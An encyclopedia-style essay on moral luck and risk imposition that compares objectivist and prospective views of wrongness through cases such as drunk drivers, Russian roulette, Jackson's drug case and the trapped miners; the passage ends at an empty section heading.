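# Whether outcomes change the wrongness of imposing a risk

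## The question and the distinctions it needs

A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, such as driving a car, prescribing a drug or demolishing a building. Most such acts hurt nobody. Philosophers disagree about whether an unreasonable risk was still wrong if nothing came of it, whether the person who took it deserves less blame than someone who took an identical risk and killed a stranger, and whether success can justify a risk afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), writers since Plato have debated how much luck in results should affect punishment. American criminal law still punishes murder more harshly than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, prescribes the same punishment for attempting and completing at least some offences.

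The standard example comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Johann Frick retells it with names and numbers in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*. Lara and Ursula both drive drunk. They are equally intoxicated and equally indifferent to other people's safety, and each has a 98% chance of getting home without incident and a 2% chance of having an accident that kills someone. The only difference between them is that Ursula runs over a child and Lara gets home.

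### Four questions about two drivers

The question of whether Ursula "did something worse" than Lara combines several questions, and a person can consistently answer them in different ways.

One question is whether the act was wrong, that is, whether Lara or Ursula ought not to have driven. This question is about what an agent may do, and it can be answered without identifying a victim. Frick makes the point through grammar, observing that "acts wrongly" describes one party, the agent.

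A "wrong", by contrast, involves two parties, and the person wronged gains a moral complaint, with grounds for resentment or for demanding an apology. Ursula gravely wronged the child she killed, because the right against physical harm is especially stringent. Lara harmed nobody, so she violated nobody's right against physical harm, but she may still have wronged the people along her route by exposing them to an unreasonable risk. Frick finds it plausible that people also have a right against such exposure, though he considers these wrongs fairly minor compared with what Ursula did.

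Philosophers usually hold that an agent wrongs someone by infringing a right only if the agent also acts impermissibly. Frick rejects this. Suppose that pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley would save so many people that the push is permissible, and the man dies. Frick thinks it would be grotesque to tell his relatives that there was nothing to forgive because nobody acted impermissibly. If he is right, an act can wrong someone without being wrong. It is an equally open question whether an act can be wrong without wronging anyone, and Lara's drive is an obvious candidate for such an act.

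Blameworthiness is how much blame an agent deserves, and it comes in degrees. Frick adds a third driver, Rita, who is far drunker than the other two and runs a 40% risk of killing someone, but also gets home. Intuitively, Rita deserves more blame than Lara. Someone who thinks outcomes affect blame can place Ursula above Rita, because Ursula killed a child and Rita did not. Someone who denies this must place Ursula below Rita, because Ursula then deserves only as much blame as Lara. Philosophers use "outcome luck" (Nagel's own category is "resultant luck") for a difference in how an agent is morally judged that comes only from how the act happened to turn out. Those who reject it usually appeal to the Control Principle, according to which people can be morally judged only for what depends on factors under their control.

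Everyone in the dispute agrees that a child's death is a worse result than an uneventful drive home, and that luck made this difference. But some of the feeling that Ursula acted worse than Lara may simply be a reaction to the worse result.

Much of the literature is about blame. In *Moral Luck*, Michael Zimmerman (2006) sorts moral judgments into judgments about virtue and vice, obligation, and responsibility. He remarks that writers on luck had given most of their attention to responsibility and rather little to the other two. So a long debate about whether Ursula is more blameworthy than Lara may include little about whether luck could make Lara's drive permissible.

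### Three senses of "wrong"

In the seventh chapter of *On What Matters* (2011), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit thought that "wrong" has several partly different senses when people act in ignorance or on false beliefs. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

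All three definitions rely on an "ordinary sense" that Parfit leaves largely unexplained. An article on his book in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests reading this sense as "mustn't be done", which is good enough for most purposes.

The same article describes a case in which an act is wrong in some of these senses but not others. An adult lets a baby enjoy a piece of candy that contains a deadly poison. The adult notices a label warning that the candy is poisonous to infants but fails to infer that the baby is in danger. Leaving the baby with the candy is wrong in the fact-relative sense, because the candy will kill the baby, and in the evidence-relative sense, because the label gives decisive reason to believe in the danger. It is not wrong in the belief-relative sense, because it would be unobjectionable if the candy were as harmless as the adult believes. If there were no label, the evidence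 would not point to any danger, and the act would be wrong only in the fact-relative sense. If instead the adult, knowing nothing of any poison, snatched the candy and threw it in the dirt for fun, this selfish act would save the baby's life. It would be wrong relative to the adult's beliefs and the evidence, but not relative to the facts.

Parfit's own examples involve a doctor whose treatment either kills or saves a patient. *On What Matters* has six of them, according to the blog summary *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011). Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the six examples cover every combination in which the verdicts disagree. In one, the doctor gives a treatment that is almost certain to save the patient and justifiably believes that it will, but it kills the patient. In another, the doctor hopes to kill the patient and gives a treatment that is almost certain to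 save them, but the patient dies anyway.

Lara's drunk drive was not wrong in the fact-relative sense, at least on the simplest reading of that sense. Had she known every relevant fact, including that she would get home without touching anyone, the danger to others would have given her no reason to stay off the road. But her drive was wrong in the evidence-relative sense. Whether it was wrong in the belief-relative sense depends on what she believed. She acted wrongly in this sense too if she knew that she was endangering people and did not care, but not if she sincerely believed that she was perfectly safe, however foolish that belief.

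Parfit's definition of evidence-relative wrongness gives the wrong verdict in cases of risk, as Benjamin Kiesewetter (2012) shows in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, using Parfit's own example of the miners. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, A or B, and the rescuers don't know which. If they flood one shaft, they have an even chance of saving all the miners or killing them all. If they flood both, they save ninety for certain. On the evidence, they ought to flood both. But under Parfit's definition, they ought to do whatever the facts would require if their beliefs were true. Their belief that the miners are in A or in B is already true, and the facts require them to flood whichever shaft is empty. The definition fails here because the evidence supports only a probability, which can't be supposed true in the way that "the candy is poisoned"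 can. For risky acts, it is safer to define evidence-relative wrongness directly, as wrongness in light of how likely the evidence makes each outcome.

The Philosophers' Magazine article also questions whether "wrong" really has several senses. It might have one sense, which people use to ask different questions: would this be wrong given all the facts, or given only what the agent believed? The article finds this proposal unsatisfying too, because it is hard to say what it means for an act to be wrong "given only" some of the facts. The dispute about outcomes remains either way, because people can agree that the verdict on Lara's drive depends on whether it is judged by the facts or by the evidence, and still disagree about which verdict settles whether she acted wrongly.

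### Chance and evidence

"Probability" needs similar care. Seth Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, distinguishes objective chances, which are features of the world that hold whatever anyone thinks about them, from evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. The half-life of carbon-14 concerns chance in the first sense. (Lazar also recognises subjective probabilities, meaning a particular person's degrees of belief.)

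One of his examples shows how much the chance of a harm can differ from the probability that the evidence supports. Allie, a demolition worker, is about to bring down a building. It has been checked, there is no noise or movement, and the probability that someone is inside is 1%. She goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped there. The 1% describes what Allie's evidence supported, but the actual chance of Bruce's death was much higher. He was already in the building when she pressed the plunger, so he was almost certain to die.

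Lara's 2% is probably also an evidential probability. Whether a child steps into the road at a given moment may be partly a matter of real chance, but much of what decided it, such as who was out walking and where, was just unknown to her. An evidential probability depends on the evidence available at the time of the choice. People know more once Lara has arrived safely, but that doesn't change what her evidence supported when she started the engine.

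The distinction also raises a problem for the fact-relative sense. If the world contains real chances, even a complete description of it at the moment Lara sets off might leave open whether anyone will die. Someone who says that wrongness depends on the facts has to say whether those facts include only the chances at the time or also the later outcome.

### Where the disagreement lies

A risk can be justified or unjustified on the evidence, and either kind may or may not result in harm. The examples below all concern ordinary driving and adapt two pairs of cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia.

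| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified on the evidence** | A driver takes every precaution, obeys the rules of the road and gets home | An equally careful driver kills a dog that runs in front of the car |
| **Unjustified on the evidence** | A driver has forgotten to have the brakes checked, and they fail on an empty street | The brakes fail in the same way, and a child is in the car's path |

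Lara belongs in the bottom left cell and Ursula in the bottom right. Allie's demolition probably belongs in the top right, although where to draw the line between the rows is open to argument. In Lazar's second version of the case, Allie hears a voice from the building. It could be a television, but the probability that someone is inside is now 80%, and she again goes ahead and kills Bruce. This risk is plainly unjustified. By accepting an 80% risk of killing someone for a commercial benefit, Allie treats avoiding that death as worth at most 1.25 times the benefit (one divided by 0.8). In the original version, the maximum is a hundred times the benefit. Lazar suspects that even a hundred may show too little respect for Bruce.

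Whether a risk is justified therefore depends on the act's purpose as well as the likelihood of harm. Many moral theories nonetheless rely heavily on the size of the risk that the individual agent imposes. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that they should rely on it less.

In the top left and bottom right cells, the facts and the evidence support the same verdict. Hardly anyone thinks that the careful driver who gets home did wrong, or that Ursula, who neglected her brakes and hit a child, did not. The dispute about wrongness is sharpest in the other two cells. If wrongness depends on the facts, the careful driver who kills did wrong, though blamelessly, and Lara did not. If it depends on the evidence, Lara did wrong and the careful driver did not. Disputes about blame turn on comparing two cells in the same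 row, where the agents took the same risk and only the outcome differs. Most people are reluctant to blame one careful driver more than the other, but they are much less sure whether Ursula is more to blame than Lara.

There are two main positions on wrongness. Objectivism is the view that an act's wrongness depends on the facts, whatever the agent believes or has evidence for. The prospective view is that it depends on the act's prospects, given the evidence when the agent chose. A less common view is that it depends on what the agent actually believes. Lazar complicates the contrast between the two main positions by counting the probability on which an agent acted among the facts that matter. On his proposal, an act that kills an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely it was to do so.

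The disagreement about wronging concerns pure risks, which are imposed risks that cause no fear or disruption and whose harm never occurs. Some philosophers hold that a pure risk can wrong the people exposed to it, while others hold that it gives them no complaint.

Parfit held that blameworthiness does not depend on luck, a view he called Kantian. Defenders of outcome luck hold that Ursula deserves more blame than Lara because Ursula killed someone. Frick thinks the two drivers are equally blameworthy if blame is only an assessment of the agent's conduct, but that Ursula is more blameworthy if blame also includes the resentment that victims and their families can fittingly feel.

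Vindication is the claim that a good outcome shows that a decision was justified, or makes it justified. Someone might take a run of safe journeys as evidence that the danger was always smaller than it looked. Saying that the safe arrival itself made the drive justified is a much stronger claim, because it means that an event after the choice would determine whether the choice was justified.

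## The view that the facts decide

G. E. Moore (2005) gave objectivism its classic statement in *Ethics*, first published in 1912. He held that an act is right if and only if nothing else the agent could have done would have produced better total results. Only the actual results count, including those nobody could have foreseen. Broad (1914), in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics*, compared this with a theory of Bertrand Russell's that takes probable consequences into account. He found Moore's theory simpler but "at first sight, much more paradoxical".

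Spelman (2017) rejects objectivism but points out in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* that philosophers have usually stated consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics in objectivist form. Consequentialists, for example, have usually told people to do whatever has the best results, without adding "as far as they can tell". W. D. Ross proposed an objective view of obligation in *The Right and the Good* but later rejected it in *Foundations of Ethics*, as Zimmerman recounts in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*.

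Graham (2021) gives the fullest recent defence of this view in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, though he calls his defence tentative. In his main example, Switch, Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen could help by turning on the light. All of Chen's evidence indicates that flipping the switch will only turn on the light. In fact, someone has connected the switch to a bomb, and flipping it will kill twenty innocent people. Objectivists say it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch.

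Many people's first reaction is that Chen would do nothing wrong. Graham doesn't think this reaction refutes objectivism, because objectivists already believe that people often do wrong without being to blame. Someone who takes your jacket from a cloakroom, with no way of knowing it isn't their own identical one, violates your property rights, but indignation would be unwarranted. Graham even thinks that Chen would be blameworthy for leaving the switch alone, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to do Gomez a favour that requires no sacrifice from her. So on his view a person can deserve blame for failing to do something that would have been wrong.

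### The argument from advice

A view with consequences like these needs a positive argument, and the usual one comes from how people give and take advice. Suppose that Chen hesitates and asks whether she ought to turn on the light, and that a bystander knows about the bomb. The argument then has five steps:

1. Chen is asking a single question, the one that a conscientious person asks when trying not to act wrongly.
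2. The bystander answers that question by telling her that she ought not to flip the switch.
3. His answer is true.
4. Until she hears it, all of Chen's evidence supports flipping the switch.
5. So what Chen ought to do, even before she hears the answer, does not depend on her evidence.

The first step rules out the easy compromise that Chen ought to flip the switch in one sense of "ought" and ought not to in another. Graham argues that a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking a single question, not combining or confusing two. Objectivists and their opponents disagree about the answer to that question. Chen's reaction also seems to support the conclusion. If she heard about the bomb, she would probably say that she had been about to do something she ought not to do, not that her duty had just changed.

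The standard reply is that Chen's duty did change, because the bystander gave her new evidence. It was fine for her to flip the switch only until he spoke. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, thought that this reply couldn't make sense of ordinary advice. She wrote that it would be "weird" to tell a man that we know something he doesn't, and that he ought not to flip his switch if we tell him what it is, but may flip it if we keep it to ourselves. An adviser normally thinks he is reporting what the other person ought to do, but the reply implies that he makes it true by speaking.

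Opponents of objectivism have tried to explain the advice in other ways. According to Spelman, Zimmerman holds that a well-informed adviser may be obliged to say "you ought not to", because saying it is best on the adviser's evidence, but that the statement is false if it is about moral obligation. This is awkward because a good adviser would be saying something untrue about morality. Spelman prefers to say that the statement is true but is only about which act would be best, not about obligation.

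Spelman supports this with a case in which Amanda sees smoke in a hotel and pulls a fire alarm that, unknown to her, someone has rigged to a bomb. The explosion kills several people. Amanda might well say later that she shouldn't have pulled the alarm, but Spelman thinks she would not say she had violated a moral obligation. He takes this as evidence that she had no obligation to leave the alarm alone. But "violated an obligation" sounds like an accusation, and people may avoid the phrase only because Amanda is blameless, which is what an objectivist would expect.

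A more damaging reply concerns advisers who know more than the agent but not everything. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post about Graham's book, points out that these advisers also tell people what they "ought" to do, and that they recommend whatever has the best prospects given their own evidence. Suppose the bystander knows only that someone has wired one of the ten switches in the building to a bomb. He tells Chen that she ought not to flip hers, which is in fact harmless. His advice seems as good an answer to her question as the fully informed bystander's was. But if objectivism is true, his advice is false, because flipping the switch would have helped Gomez and hurt nobody.

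An objectivist who says that this bystander was justified in saying something untrue can hardly object when Zimmerman says much the same about the fully informed bystander. The argument from advice makes it hard to believe that what someone "ought" to do always depends on the evidence they had before asking. But it does not show that "ought" depends on all the facts, because people seem equally happy to use the word relative to what the best-informed person in the conversation knows.

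### Day's End

Thomson makes her remark about the weird adviser while discussing rights and a case she calls Day's End. B always comes home at nine in the evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, through a series of unpredictable coincidences, this causes a small flash of lightning in the house next door. The flash badly burns his neighbour, A.

A claim is a right that one person has against another. Thomson's Harm Thesis is that people have a claim against others that those others not cause them harm, which implies that B infringed a claim of A's. B was not at fault, and the natural objection is that nobody infringes a claim without being at fault. Thomson gives several reasons for rejecting this requirement.

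One reason for this view is that people clearly do infringe claims without fault in other cases. For example, a manufacturer has contracted to supply a hundred widgets to each of two companies and finds, through no fault of its own, that it can make only a hundred in time. At least one company will not get everything it has a claim to. Another reason is that it would be strange to tell B that he will violate A's right if we inform him about the lightning, but not if we say nothing.

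Her last reason starts from a variant in which B knows about the lightning and flips the switch anyway. Everyone would agree that he then infringes a claim of A's. Thomson asks how A could have a claim that B not burn her culpably if she had no claim that B not burn her. The argument is neat but inconclusive, because some claims do seem to concern a person's state of mind. For example, people plausibly have a claim against being lied to without having a claim against ever hearing a falsehood. The widget example is more persuasive, although the manufacturer had signed two contracts and B had made no such commitment to A.

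Thomson also concludes that B ought not to flip the switch. If A has a claim that B not harm her, and flipping the switch will harm her, then she has a claim at least as stringent that he not flip it, and the only good that will come of flipping it is a lit hallway. Flipping it would be permissible if it would save five lives and give A only a very minor burn, but saving five lives would not justify it if the burn would seriously and permanently disable her. B knows nothing about the lightning or the five people in any of these versions, so on Thomson's view unknown benefits can justify an act just as unknown harms can make it wrong. Thomson adds that if there were time for B to ask A's permission, he ought to ask, even though he has no idea that there is anything to ask about.

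The case supports the claim about rights better than the claim about what B ought to do. Thomson says that she is using "ought" objectively and invites her readers to do the same. For readers who decline, the only difficulty is the case of the weird adviser, and the case of the half-informed bystander makes it less serious. Thomson kept the two claims further apart in an earlier essay, "Imposing Risks", which Zimmerman (2006) discusses in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*. She imagines accidentally causing a neighbour's death by turning on her stove, and holds that she ought not to have caused the death but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Frick's distinction between wronging someone and acting wrongly leaves room for a similar position on Day's End, on which B wronged A by burning her but did not act wrongly in turning on his light.

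Another complaint is that B could not have used the fact that he ought not to flip the switch. According to a review in Jotwell, Oberdiek holds that moral norms must guide action, so our duties must take account of how little we can find out, and he criticises Thomson for letting the actual facts decide. Graham replies by comparing morality with self-interest. Hedonism holds that a person's well-being depends on the pleasures and pains they actually have. A selfish person who accepts hedonism can still use it under uncertainty, by working out how much pleasure each option might bring and applying a sensible rule for choosing among gambles. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person couldn't use an objective moral theory in the same way. This seems right, but it means that people need the rule for choosing among gambles, as well as the theory of wrongness, to decide what to do.

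### Russian roulette

The Harm Thesis covers only harm that actually happens, so it implies that B would not have infringed any claim if the flash had gone off in an empty room. This isn't much of a problem for the thesis in B's case, because he was entirely innocent, but it is a much bigger problem when the agent knows about the danger.

A man puts one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger for fun. The chamber under the hammer is empty, and the stranger never finds out. On the man's evidence, he had a one in six chance of killing the stranger. But the position of the round is one of the facts, and given that position, pulling the trigger was not going to hurt anybody. If the facts decide, the act seems to have been permissible.

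Most people find this very hard to accept. *Running Risks Morally* assumes the opposite even in a milder case. It calls a driver who runs a red light immoral because she endangers people, even though she never harms anyone. Spelman says objectivism is inconsistent with the wrongness of taking unreasonable risks, and he considers this a central reason to give it up.

Moore admitted that this kind of consequence of his view could seem outrageous. He replied that people confuse whether an act was wrong with whether the agent deserves blame. When a well-chosen act turns out badly because of an unforeseeable accident, he thought, we naturally say that the agent is not to blame, but this doesn't imply that the act was right. Conversely, someone who chooses an act with every reason to expect bad results may deserve the severest condemnation, even if the act turns out to have been right. On this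 view, the roulette player deserves severe blame although he did nothing wrong. Moore called this a paradox but saw no reason to reject it.

Moore's account of blame has a further problem. He thought that calling someone blameworthy implies that it would be right to blame them, and that this depends partly on whether blame would stop them from doing similar things again. But blaming is itself an act, so by his own criterion it is right only if its actual results are the best available. If telling the roulette player off would provoke him into another round, then on this account he does not deserve to be told off. Graham avoids this problem by treating people as blameworthy when guilt, resentment or indignation towards them would be appropriate, whatever those emotions would achieve.

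An objectivist also has difficulty saying what the player is to blame for. Holly Smith's *Subjective Rightness* (2010) shows why, using the example of three security guards who have to direct office workers out of a skyscraper after a plane has crashed into it.

Tom, a guard, believes that the lifts will stop working, so he sends people down the stairs. The building collapses and kills them, but the lifts would have got them out. Joan, another guard, also believes that the lifts will fail, but she sends everyone at her ex-husband's firm to them because she has a grudge against him. The lifts work, and these people would have died on the stairs. Moore's distinction easily accounts for both cases. Tom did the wrong thing but believed it was right, and Joan did the right thing but believed it was wrong.

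Pete is less sure of the facts. He thinks there is an 80% chance the lifts will fail and a 50% chance that people on the stairs won't get out in time. He chooses the stairs, and everyone dies, though the lifts would have saved them. Pete is clearly not to blame, but this can't be because he believed he was doing the right thing, since he didn't know which choice was right. Smith concludes that moral theory needs a separate idea of what is right in light of the agent's beliefs.

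The roulette player poses the opposite problem, because he doesn't believe that pulling the trigger is wrong in Moore's sense. He believes, quite reasonably, that it will probably hurt nobody. If people were blameworthy only for doing what they believe to be wrong, he would be blameless. An objectivist who wants to condemn him has to say that it can be blameworthy to run too high a risk of doing something seriously wrong. Graham can say this because, according to *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, he thinks that wrongness comes in degrees, and that a conscientious person would choose an option that is certain to be slightly wrong over one that risks a much graver wrong.

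That makes objectivism consistent with blaming the player, but it raises a problem. Graham identifies wrongness as what a conscientious person asks about when deciding what to do. Suppose such a person is holding the revolver and asks whether it would be wrong to pull the trigger. The objectivist would have to answer "probably not, but don't". Critics will say that he wanted to know the second half of this answer. The blog post suggests that there is probably little left to argue about, because conscientious people ultimately care about something objective that comes in degrees, while their evidence determines what they should choose.

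Moore thought that, before an act, we can be justified in telling someone he ought to do it even if this turns out to be false, provided it was very probably true. This doesn't help with Russian roulette. If pulling the trigger is wrong only if the gun fires, then "you ought not to pull the trigger" has a one in six chance of being true, yet anyone in the room would be justified in saying it.

The miners case from the previous section is an even bigger problem for Moore. The rescuers should flood both shafts, even though they know that this is not the best act available. By Moore's criterion, "you ought to flood both" therefore has no chance of being true. Frank Jackson's case of a doctor choosing between three drugs has the same structure.

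Two critics use the miners case to argue that objective "oughts" give bad guidance even to people who know them. Either the rescuers ought to flood shaft A or they ought to flood shaft B, so it seems to follow that they ought to flood a single shaft. They could know this, but acting on it would still be reckless. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) defends the objective "ought" by denying that the conclusion follows. Flooding a single shaft might mean flooding the wrong one and killing everybody, and nobody objectively ought to do that. This seems a good answer to the critics, but the rescuers still know only that one of two acts is the one they ought to do, and they have no safe way of acting on that knowledge.

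### Lucky gambles that are still wrong

Objectivists don't approve of every gamble that turns out well, though roulette can make it look as if they do. Moore's criterion compares what an act produced with what the alternatives would have produced, so a risky act that ended well was still wrong if a safer one would have had a better outcome.

Suppose a flood is about to reach a village of a hundred people. An official can send everyone over an old bridge or up a hill track. The bridge has an 80% chance of holding, in which case ninety people will get out in time. If it collapses, nobody will survive. The expected number of survivors by the bridge is 0.8 × 90, or 72. The track carries no such risk, and the official knows how many people it would save. She chooses the bridge, it holds, and ninety people live.

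| The track would have saved | Judged by the facts | Judged by expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Wrong, because five more people would have lived | Wrong, because 72 is less than 95 |
| 85 | Right, because 90 is more than 85 | Wrong, because 72 is less than 85 |
| 70 | Right, because 90 is more than 70 | Right, because 72 is more than 70 |

The gamble succeeded in all three rows, but the objectivist still condemns it in the top row. The two standards disagree about the successful gamble only when the track would have saved more than 72 people but fewer than 90. If the bridge had collapsed, the facts would have made the choice wrong in every row, including the bottom one, where the evidence had narrowly favoured it.

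Objectivists therefore can't call a gamble right just because it ended well. They also need to know what would have happened otherwise, which is often harder to find out than what did happen. Moore's criterion makes this even harder because it counts an action's total results. If an uneventful game of Russian roulette leads the player to try again next month and kill someone, the first game may have been wrong.

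However, the comparison often gives the expected verdict for an odd reason. In the top row, the official acted wrongly because five more people would have lived if she had used the track. The verdict would be the same if she had chosen a safe route that saved ninety people over a safe route that saved ninety-five, so on this view the 20% chance of drowning the whole village adds nothing to the wrongness of her choice.

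Russian roulette shows the same thing. Moore's standard is so demanding that the player almost certainly did wrong, because he could have spent the evening on something more useful. Anyone who spent it watching television almost certainly did wrong for the same reason. But if the player's only alternative was to stare at the wall, and the game amused him and had no further effects, then by Moore's standard he ought to have pulled the trigger.

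In Thomson's kind of objectivism, benefits justify harm less easily. She thinks that even saving five lives would not justify giving A a disabling burn. But the sleeping stranger still has no complaint based on the claims against harm that she thinks people have.

### Chances among the facts

An objectivist might try to solve the problem by counting the risk itself as one of the facts. Graham's definitions allow this for some risks. He calls facts about how the world seems from the agent's perspective subjective circumstances, and he counts all other facts as objective. An objective chance, in Lazar's sense, is one of these objective facts. So an objectivist could hold that it is wrong to expose someone to a real chance of death for fun, even if that person survives.

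This would work if the player had connected the trigger to a radioactive sample, so that the gun fired only if an atom decayed in the next minute. It works badly for an ordinary revolver, because once the cylinder has stopped, the round is either under the hammer or not, and the chance of firing it is close to one or close to zero. The one-in-six figure describes what the player could know. An objectivist might say that the wrong lay in spinning the cylinder, but a man who picked up a revolver that someone else had already spun and pulled the trigger would be no better.

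The objectivist could instead count the probability that the agent's evidence supported, as Lazar proposes. But by Graham's definitions, this view is a form of ecumenism rather than objectivism, because it makes wrongness depend partly on the agent's perspective and partly on everything else. Graham thinks that none of the arguments against objectivism is conclusive, but that if one of them did succeed, some form of ecumenism would be true.

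People may also have a right against being put at risk, which the player would infringe even if the chamber were empty. A defender of this right would still have to say whose probabilities count. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* argues that the recent attempts to show that imposing a risk can itself be a harm fail, whether risk is understood subjectively or objectively. If this is correct, the right against being put at risk doesn't follow from a right against being harmed. Thomson's Harm Thesis then wouldn't cover the sleeping stranger, and an objectivist would have to argue for the right against risk separately.

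## The view that the evidence at the time decides

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the drug case in 1991 as an argument against judging acts by their actual consequences. In the version that Spelman quotes, a doctor, Jill, has to treat John, who has "a minor but not trivial skin complaint". Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint but won't completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which.

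Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, discusses a version with numbers, in which the partial cure is certain. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, no treatment 0, and the patient's death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, Jill's options look like this:

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give A** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
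| **Give B** | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| **Give C** | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| **Give nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. For drug B, that is 0.5 × 50 plus 0.5 × −100, or −25.

Jill should clearly give drug A. But she knows that one of the other drugs, B or C, would do John more good. By Moore's criterion, giving A is certain to be wrong, while giving B or C has an even chance of being right. A doctor who cared only about avoiding wrongdoing in Moore's sense would therefore give B or C and risk her patient's life.

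Jill would have to be more than 93% sure that B was the cure for it to have a higher expected value than A. That threshold is too low for a skin complaint, because the values here make John's death only twice as bad as a complete cure is good. If his death had a value of −10,000, she would have to be about 99.9% sure.

This case is harder for objectivists than Graham's Switch, in which Chen doesn't know that the light switch will set off a bomb. Objectivists can say that Chen tried to do the right thing and failed through no fault of her own. But Jill has made no mistake, and she isn't trying to do what is objectively best.

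The miners case, which Donald Regan had published in 1980, has the same structure. Flooding one shaft leaves an expected fifty survivors, while flooding both leaves ninety for certain. According to Littlejohn, Michael Zimmerman was inclined to agree with Moore and Thomson until some of Regan's examples changed his mind.

### Zimmerman's prospective view

Zimmerman adds the premise that conscientious people never deliberately do what they believe to be wrong overall. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would deliberately give drug A, knowing that it isn't in fact the best drug, so she can't believe that giving it is wrong. If she is right, an act can be less than objectively best without being wrong. Zimmerman concludes that people ought to do whatever is prospectively best, roughly whatever has the highest expectable value given their evidence.

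"Expectable" is his own term. Expected value combines the probability of each outcome with the value that the outcome really has. Expectable value also allows for uncertainty about how good or bad the outcomes are. Suppose an operation has a 50% chance of giving a dog another year of life. The year is really worth 20, but the vet's moral evidence makes it equally likely to be worth 20 or 60. The operation's expected value is 0.5 × 20 = 10. Its expectable value is 0.5 × 40 = 20, because 40 is the average of 20 and 60. Two people who agree on every non-moral probability can therefore have different obligations if they have different evidence about how much the outcomes are worth.

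An option's expectable value depends on the probabilities and values that the evidence supports at the time of the choice, so later events cannot change it. If another option had better prospects, the act was wrong when the agent chose it and remains wrong however it turns out. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger, and the stranger's death counts as −1,000 and the man's amusement as 1. Pulling the trigger has an expectable value of 1 − 1,000/6, or about −166, while leaving the gun alone has a value of 0. He therefore acted wrongly even if the chamber turns out to be empty. By the same reasoning, a careful driver who kills a dog did nothing wrong if driving carefully was the best option on the evidence.

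This reasoning also applies to non-consequentialists. Zimmerman discusses an example of Ross's in which someone borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday. Ross first held that the borrower's duty is to get the book back to its owner by then. He noticed the "curious" consequence that a borrower who packs the book carelessly has done his duty if it arrives, while one who packs it carefully has failed if it gets lost. Much like Moore, he replied that careless conduct can be morally bad even when it fulfils an obligation. He later decided that the duty is only to aim at returning the book, so a careless borrower who sincerely aims at it has done his duty whether or not the book arrives. Zimmerman holds that the borrower must do what is most likely to get the book back in time, so a borrower who packs it carelessly fails in his duty even if it arrives undamaged and on time.

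Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. She argues that if goodness matters, possible losses matter as well as possible gains, and it would be irrational to pursue the best option whatever the risk. She calls people who do this "bestness fetishists". But she confines the argument to theories based on goodness. In a pure deontology, where rules determine what is right and goodness plays no role, an agent who doesn't know which act is right has no second-best option to settle for.

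Zimmerman thinks any moral theory can make room for degrees. If you have insulted Bert, apologizing in person might suit the situation best, leaving a brief message on his answering machine less well, and sending a letter that repeats the insults not at all. Hardly anyone's morality lacks degrees altogether. Even people who think killing and breaking promises are both always wrong would rather risk breaking a promise than take the same risk of killing someone.

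Allowing for moral uncertainty is more troublesome. Littlejohn imagines a father choosing between two vaccines that protect his daughter equally well against cervical cancer. One also protects against a sexually transmitted virus, which he considers a drawback because he wants fear of disease to deter her from premarital sex. If his moral outlook counts as evidence, the less protective vaccine might have the higher expectable value, and he would be right to choose it. Zimmerman could reply that a conviction isn't evidence, but he would then have to explain what moral evidence is. Mason avoids this problem by asking which act would be sensible for someone whose beliefs, probability estimates and grasp of what matters were all reasonable. Her version is better suited to judging people who endanger others, because someone who has learned to think that strangers' lives hardly matter shouldn't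 be free to risk them for that reason.

Littlejohn also tries to use the drug case against Zimmerman. You have a safe drug worth 40, and your former statistics professor offers you two more. One cures quickly and is worth 80, and the other kills slowly and is worth −200. He will truthfully tell you which one cures if you solve a problem about defective widgets. If you get it wrong, he will mentally flip a coin to decide whether to tell you the truth.

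Alphatown supplies 40% of the widgets, and 3% of those are defective. Betaville supplies the other 60%, and 6% of those are defective. Asked how likely it is that a defective widget came from Betaville, you answer 75%, and the professor names a drug. Your answer is correct, since 4.8% of all the widgets are defective and 3.6% are both defective and from Betaville. A perfect reasoner with your evidence would therefore be sure that the drug he named was the cure. But if you were bad at probability, it would be crazy to stake a life on your answer, and Littlejohn says he would give the safe drug.

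One reply is that your evidence includes evidence about how reliable your arithmetic is. If that evidence makes your answer 60% likely to be correct, the named drug is 80% likely to be the cure, because the professor might also tell the truth after a wrong answer. The expected value of giving it is then 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 200, or 24, which is less than the alternative's 40. Your answer would have to be at least 71% likely to be correct for the named drug to be the better choice.

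Littlejohn worries that the prospective view makes obligations depend on self-confidence, so that overconfident people ought to gamble. But a record of failed mathematics exams is evidence about someone's reliability however confident they feel. The prospective view can meet this objection if the record counts as evidence and the feeling of confidence does not, although this leaves it unclear how much a person's evidence includes.

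### Can an objectivist give drug A?

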